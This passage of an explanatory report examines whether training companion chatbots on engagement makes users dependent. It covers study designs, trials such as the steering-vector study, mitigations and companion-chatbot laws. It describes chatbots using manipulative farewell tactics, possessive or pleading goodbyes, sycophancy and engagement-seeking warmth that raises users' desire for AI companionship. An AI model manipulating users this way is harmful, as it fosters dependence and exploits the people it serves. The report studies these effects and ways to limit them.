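X contains the variables that predict the outcome, such as earlier chatbot use, and W contains those that predict whether someone answers. β and γ are their respective weights. φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. σ is the spread in the outcome that X doesn't explain. The key quantity is ρ, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on answering and on the outcome. If ρ is zero, data from the people who answered are unbiased once X is accounted for.

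The estimate of ρ for intensity of chatbot use was 0.29. If σ is about 1, someone with a 37% chance of answering gets a correction of 0.30 standard deviations, and someone with an 80% chance gets 0.10. People who answer despite a low chance of doing so probably have some unmeasured reason to, so the model adjusts more for them.

The correction is most credible when it uses a variable that affects whether people answer the second survey but does not affect the outcome. The best candidate in this survey is the number of tasks a participant had successfully completed on Prolific. Each extra standard deviation doubled the odds of answering. But people who do many paid online tasks may also spend less time with others in person, which the study treats as a cause of low well-being. The model corrects only for missing second surveys, not for people who left Character.AI before the first.

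### Sudden product changes

Sometimes a company changes its app for everyone at once. Users don't choose the date, so the change can work like an experiment.

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 is the best-known case. Yuan and colleagues report that it caused widespread distress, citing a study of the event by De Freitas and co-authors that examines "identity discontinuity", the sense that a companion is no longer the same one. The distress is good evidence that many users were already attached to their chatbots, but it doesn't show whether Replika had caused that attachment or people who attach easily had kept using it.

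Comparing Replika's logs from before and after it removed erotic role-play in February 2023 also wouldn't show whether individual users changed. If users who wanted erotic role-play left, romantic messages would become rarer even if nobody's tastes changed. Italy's block on Replika that same month also changed the mix of users, for an unrelated reason. A better study would take everyone who was active in January 2023, including those who later quit, and compare people who had used erotic role-play with people who never had. It would still estimate the effect of losing a feature, which could be quite different from the effect of training on engagement.

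Character.AI began restricting minors in October 2025, which directly changed the makeup of its audience. Suppose that minors had sent 20% of all messages, and that 10% of minors' messages and 35% of adults' messages were romantic. Removing the minors would raise the overall romantic share from 30% to 35%, even if no remaining user changed their behavior.

Because of the age limit, people aged 17 years and 11 months lost access to open-ended chat, while people who had just turned 18 kept it. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a study that followed both could estimate how losing the chatbot affected the younger one. It would have to account for teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app, and for the younger group regaining access within weeks, when they turn 18. Again, it would measure the effect of access to Character.AI, not the separate effect of how its models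 were trained.

### Random assignment of use

Trials that assign people to use a companion have the same limitation. The 21-day trial that compared a companion with word games, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025), found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. This is evidence about using a companion, at least for three weeks. It says little about training on engagement, because the total effect of using an app has two parts:

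Engagement-trained chatbot − no chatbot = (engagement-trained − plain chatbot) + (plain chatbot − no chatbot)

Suppose people score 50 for loneliness without a chatbot, 44 with one not trained on engagement, and 50 with an engagement-trained one. A trial comparing the engagement-trained chatbot with word games would find no effect, even though the training had removed a six-point benefit. If the trial found harm, it would not show that the training was responsible, since a chatbot without it might be just as harmful.

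A trial can instead give everyone a chatbot and vary its design. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, reports a trial of this kind with ChatGPT. The final sample of 981 people used it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

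People who chatted longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But they chose how long to chat, and a bad month may have led some of them to talk to ChatGPT more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how the same people would have fared without one.

The comparisons between voice and text also need care because the researchers adjusted them for time spent. After that adjustment, people who used the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voice had made people chat for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who chatted for six minutes a day, the voice users were therefore typical and the text users unusually keen. If keen users are more prone to dependence, the voice will look protective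 even if it has no effect. Comparing everyone assigned to each mode, regardless of usage, would avoid this problem.

Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline includes any attachment that formed in that week. People who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of it. The apps may have changed them, or they may already have been people who become dependent easily.

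### A trial that changed the chatbot's behaviour

The trial closest to the question of this section comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's internal activity as it writes:

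Steered activity = normal activity + λ × vector

The model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. At λ = 1, it was warm, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. In tests, users' requests for a different style barely affected the steered model but often changed the style of a model that had only been given instructions.

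The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one session, 1,820 finished, and dropout didn't differ between the conditions.

The table compares everyone whose model sought a relationship (λ above 0) with everyone whose model avoided one (λ below 0). The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

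| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, 20th session | +4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

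The rise in people's intention to seek companionship is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change what its users say they want. Selection can't easily explain the rise, because people were randomly assigned to models, nearly everyone stayed, and the schedule limited how much anyone could chat. In a separate study of 1,506 people, a single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, which suggests that repetition matters. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

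Wanting and liking also diverged. Over the month, people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging, but they grew sadder each week about the conversations ending. A company that tracked only the ratings would think the models were becoming less appealing, even though demand for companionship was higher than it would have been with a colder model.

The study compares warm models with cold ones, so it doesn't show how much more effect a warm model has than an ordinary one. Some of the gap may come from cold models putting people off. Attachment and the wish for companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, so more warmth did not always have a larger effect. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28.

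The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery. Participants' intentions may not match what they actually do. To test this, the trial let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. Overall, 44% did, with no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups.

Two pieces of evidence for the feedback loop are missing. The researchers trained the vector on warm and cold responses written by language models, so it may not resemble what a platform gets by training on replies or retention. Participants also rated only their own model, so a difference in ratings between groups using different models could come from the models or the raters. Only a change in the raters would alter the feedback on the same response.

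### Following everyone in an A/B test

A company can directly test how training on engagement affects users by randomly assigning new users to two chatbots that differ only in their training signal. But the comparison stays fair only if the company follows everyone it assigned, because most users leave the app and those who stay may differ between the groups.

In the earlier example based on Chai's best result, each group has 10,000 people, of whom 800 are active on day 30 with the plain chatbot and 1,042 with the optimised one. Suppose the company surveys only these active users and finds that 240 of the 800 (30%) and 365 of the 1,042 (35%) are emotionally dependent. The optimised chatbot would appear to raise dependence by five percentage points.

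Now assume that everyone who would stay with the plain chatbot would also stay with the optimised one. The 1,042 then consist of 800 such people and 242 whom only the optimised chatbot kept. What happened to the 800 depends on who the other 242 are:

| If the extra 242 are | Dependent among the 800 | Effect on the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All dependent | 123 (15%) | −15 points |
| None dependent | 365 (46%) | +16 points |

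The survey results are consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit to the people who would have stayed anyway. Surveying all 10,000 people in each group, including those who had deleted the app, would show the effect of the assignment on everyone. This is difficult because people who quit have little reason to answer. If the optimised chatbot also affects which of them answer, the bias returns.

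### The decisive experiment

Even a complete follow-up leaves one ambiguity. At the end of an ordinary A/B test, the two groups are still talking to different chatbots, so a difference in their messages may be a reaction to the chatbot in front of them. To find out whether the users themselves have changed, the company would have to give both groups the same one:

1. Recruit people as they sign up, before any version has affected them, and ask about their loneliness, their relationships and what they want from a companion.
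2. Assign them at random to one of two chatbots. Both start from the same language model and have the same characters, memory and notifications. The company trains one on engagement labels and the other on annotators' judgements of quality.
3. Let people use the app as much or as little as they like for six months.
4. Invite everyone back, including those who quit, and give them all the same third chatbot for a month, with an empty memory.
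5. Compare what the two original groups want, what they do and how they rate responses.

The third chatbot should be unfamiliar to everyone. If one group kept its old chatbot, researchers could mistake familiarity for a change in taste, as may have happened in MiniMax's tests on long-term users.

The results would divide a difference in the data into parts that logs alone can't separate. With invented numbers for the romantic share of messages, they might look like this:

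| Comparison | Engagement-trained group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users, with their original chatbots | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| The same people, all with the third chatbot | 41% | 34% | 7 points |
| Everyone assigned, with the third chatbot, counting each person equally | 25% | 22% | 3 points |

Five of the 12 points disappear when the groups use the same chatbot, so they were a reaction to the original chatbots. Another four disappear when the company includes people who quit and stops giving extra weight to people who send more messages. The last three are a lasting change in what people ask for. Some of the four points could also reflect lasting change, if the engagement-trained chatbot led people to write more. The company can check this by comparing how many messages each group sends to the third chatbot.

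To measure feedback, the company would show everyone the same conversations, each with the same two responses, and ask which response they prefer. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this holds the input x fixed, so any difference between the groups must be a difference in P(y | x).

Such an experiment would need many people, because the effects may be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the difference in emotional health between emotional and political conversations was 0.06 standard deviations, which would take about 4,400 people per group to detect. Chai's 30-day tests had larger groups than that, so a platform could recruit enough people, but persuading half of them to return after six months would be difficult.

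There is also an ethical objection to giving thousands of people a chatbot that may make them dependent. Companies that run A/B tests on engagement already take this risk, usually without measuring the harm. Researchers could reduce the risk by regularly checking participants' well-being and setting a rule for stopping early.

Finally, the company could train one reward model on each group's preferences from the last month and use both to select from the same candidate responses. If the selections matched, the changes in users would not affect the next chatbot through its reward model, even if they mattered a great deal to the users. If the engagement-trained group's reward model selected jealous captains more often, the changes that one chatbot had caused in its users would be influencing the next chatbot.

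## Limits on optimising for engagement

A company can weaken the feedback loop at any stage, from the labels it collects to how people leave the app. Several platforms already use some of these measures, but no published trial has tested whether any of them reduces emotional dependence on a companion app. Most laws regulate the product rather than how the model is trained.

### Changing what counts as a good response

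Meta and MiniMax already rely mainly on paid annotators rather than on whether users keep chatting. Annotation costs more and produces fewer labels. It also still optimises for engagement if the company asks annotators which response is more engaging, as Meta does. Asking which response is better for the user would avoid that, but annotators see only a transcript, so they might mark down a dark romance that the user enjoys and can easily stop.

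A company could instead ask users the next day, or a month later, whether they were glad they had the conversation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users would then answer with system 2, the forward-looking part of the mind, after the immediate appeal of the chat had faded. The closest evidence comes from Milli and colleagues, who re-ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted. They asked about each tweet straight away, so later reflection remains untested.

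The main drawback of asking users to judge their conversations is a shortage of data. Chai's users already seem to ignore most requests for a rating, and people who have deleted the app are even less likely to answer. A single answer about a whole evening also covers dozens of responses. And someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may sincerely say they are glad of every conversation.

### Reweighting the data

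If a user sends n messages, a company can give each message a weight of 1/n, so that every user counts equally. In the invented app described earlier, which settled at 1,000 light users and 250 heavy ones, this cuts heavy users' share of the training data from 83% to 20%.

That is still twice their share of sign-ups, because heavy users stay for longer. If a share ν of a group stays each month, its members stay for 1/(1 − ν) months on average, which is 1.11 months for the light users and 2.5 for the heavy ones. Dividing each person's weight by this figure restores the mix at sign-up:

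Light users: 1,000 / 1.11 = 900

Heavy users: 250 / 2.5 = 100

The drawback is noise, because a few messages from someone who soon left now count for more than thousands from a regular user. Those messages also show what the person rejected, not what would have kept them. Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which gives extra weight to examples the model handles badly, has some experimental support, but only for text prediction.

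Reweighting can correct for changes in the mix of users, but not for changes in the users themselves. If the chatbot has given a user a taste for jealous captain characters, that taste stays in the user's data whatever weight the company gives it. Reweighting also doesn't change the label, so a cliffhanger that gets a reply still counts as a success. Its commercial drawback is that it reduces the influence of the users most likely to pay.

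### Holding the model back

Engineers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the new model close to a reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

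reference probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose 1% of the reference model's farewells are possessive, and these score one point higher than the others. The possessive share rises to 2.7% with a penalty of β = 1, and to 60% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.2.

The choice of reference model matters as much as β. If the company uses its latest release as the reference for each round of training, five rounds at β = 1 also end at 60%, because each round multiplies the odds by e. A fixed reference model prevents this build-up as long as the rewards stay the same, but it becomes more outdated every year.

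A company can also cap the reward. If every score above 2 counts as 2, a pleading farewell that scores 3 has no advantage over a warm one that scores 2.1. Meta's limit on win rates has a similar purpose, though the evidence for it comes from one failed version. Penalties and caps apply to a gripping plot as well as to emotional pressure, so they hold back good changes along with bad ones.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty on changes in users' preferences is more direct, but it reduced engagement in their simulation and required a model of how people change. Such a model would be hard to check for companion apps, where nobody has measured those changes well.

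### Choosing versions differently

A long holdout can detect the slow effects that Meta's seven-day tests miss. For a year, the company keeps, say, 1% of new users on a chatbot trained without engagement labels and compares them with people who joined at the same time and received every update. Unlike context swapping, which hides slow effects from the selection process, a holdout reveals them so that the company can reject harmful versions. However, the holdout users miss a year of improvements.

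The company could also release a version only if it raises retention without making users noticeably worse off. Suppose that it wants to rule out a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing. For an 80% chance of doing so when there is no real difference, using a one-sided 5% test, it needs

12.4 / 0.05² ≈ 4,950 answers per group

If one in five people answers, each group needs about 25,000 users. That is feasible for a large platform, but Chai's three-hour tests on 5,000 users were too small.

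A general wellbeing score would not have ruled out the relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial, even though they affected people's desire for AI companionship. The survey should therefore also include a question on whether people have tried to cut down their use. Even then, selecting versions by survey answers favours chatbots that lead people to give good answers, which flattery might do.

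### Breaks, limits and easy exits

Letting users leave easily is the limit with the best evidence, because people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment left sooner after a neutral farewell than after any of the tactics meant to keep them talking. A company can instruct its chatbot to accept goodbyes, and would lose little engagement beyond a few irritated messages from users who were trying to leave.

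There is less evidence for break reminders. A student interviewed in Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026) said that pop-ups showing her chat time helped her keep track of it, but one user's account in a Chinese state-run newspaper is weak evidence. Many reminders appear only after two or three hours of continuous use, so someone who chats for an hour four times a day never sees them. Reminders that the chatbot is not human may help even less, because some heavy users are deeply attached to chatbots they already regard as machines.

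Time limits are more forceful, and may cost companies less than they fear. If a limit had halved the time people spent on Character.AI in August 2026, and advertising revenue and computing costs had fallen in proportion, the company would have lost about $1.25 million in advertising and saved about $3.5 million in computing. The saving could be smaller because some of the computing bill may pay for training. The greater risk is that subscribers would leave for an app without a limit.

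### What the law covers

As of December 2026, the main laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with disclosure, suicide risk and children. China's rules come closest to regulating what a company optimises for.

| Law | Disclosure | Crisis response | Minors | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | If a user could be misled | Yes | Break reminders, limits on sexual content | No |
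| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Notices to children | Yes | Age checks, time limits, parental controls | Indirectly, through risk assessments |
| New York (2025) | All users | Yes | No separate rules | No |
| China (2026) | All users | Yes | No virtual partners or relatives | Bans dependence as a service goal |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it was human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

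An earlier draft went further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). It would have required companies to have regular independent audits and to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause on rewards and engagement covered the chatbot's behaviour and not its training, but a company that trained on replies would have struggled to comply.

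Legislators had removed both requirements by September 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the engagement clause restricted speech and would face strict scrutiny, the toughest test in American constitutional law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes the group as doubting that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. It is unclear whether this argument led to the removal. After the changes, one technology trade group switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, as CalMatters (2025) reported, while some child-safety groups turned against it.

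In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The default settings limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, though special provisions on memory apply to those aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must check users' ages or give everyone the children's protections, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

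These defaults restrict several ways of bringing users back, including the per-user memory loop. The law also requires a risk assessment before the release of a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, and independent child-safety audits. If routine model updates counted as substantial modifications, a company that tests models as quickly as Chai does would have to test more slowly or keep those models away from children.

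New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) requires companies to tell users at the start of a chat, and every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. The opening notice is required at most once a day. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

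### China, the EU and federal action

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by a law firm, shows that they cover several stages of the loop:

- **Goals:** Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
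- **Behaviour:** Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- **Training data:** Article 16 requires separate consent before a company trains on sensitive personal information from chats, unless another law provides otherwise.
- **Breaks:** Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a pop-up if a user shows signs of dependence.
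- **Exits:** Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and bars it from prolonging the conversation to keep them.

Article 19 appears to outlaw most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. Article 10 is harder to enforce, because a company that trains on retention can say its goal is satisfaction, and the same data may support either description. Companies must submit safety assessments at launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments cover training data and time spent on the service, which could give regulators evidence that outside researchers lack.

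The rules themselves allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and regulators can also order a service to close. The rules probably don't cover foreign providers, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They should therefore apply to MiniMax's Xingye in China but not to Talkie's American users.

The EU's AI Act has no specific rules for companion chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether or not the distortion is intended, but regulators would still have to show the harm, and no study has yet linked such harm to engagement training. At the federal level in the United States, the FTC has ordered chatbot companies to provide information about engagement, but the orders do not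 limit it.

### Objections from companies and users

Technology companies argue that people value personalisation. Meta made this argument against California's new restrictions on social media feeds and added that personalisation helps it show teenagers suitable content, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). But a chatbot can adapt to a user's age and interests without a reward model that learns from how long people stay. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that TechNet, an industry group, preferred stronger parental controls under existing laws. Parental controls would not protect adults, who can also become dependent.

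The free-speech objection is more serious for American rules on what a chatbot may say. A rule about which user data a company may use for training, or which tests it must run before release, might be easier to defend because it doesn't prescribe the chatbot's words. No court has settled this question for companion chatbots.

Users have more to lose from limits than companies' arguments suggest. The student who liked the pop-ups also told Global Times that it was hard to find anyone in real life so compatible with her. A 16-year-old used Doubao, a Chinese chatbot app, when he had problems and didn't know whom to talk to, but stopped after it suspended the feature that let users create characters. A limit may take away an hour of comfort that someone with few alternatives can't replace.

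This objection is strongest against bans and fixed limits on adults, who may reasonably choose to spend their evenings writing sea stories with a chatbot. It is much weaker against making it easy to leave or changing the training signal, since users never chose to have their replies train the chatbot to keep them talking. Letting users set their own limits is a compromise. Dana could decide in the afternoon that the captain should say goodnight at eleven, and the app could make her wait until the next day to change the limit.
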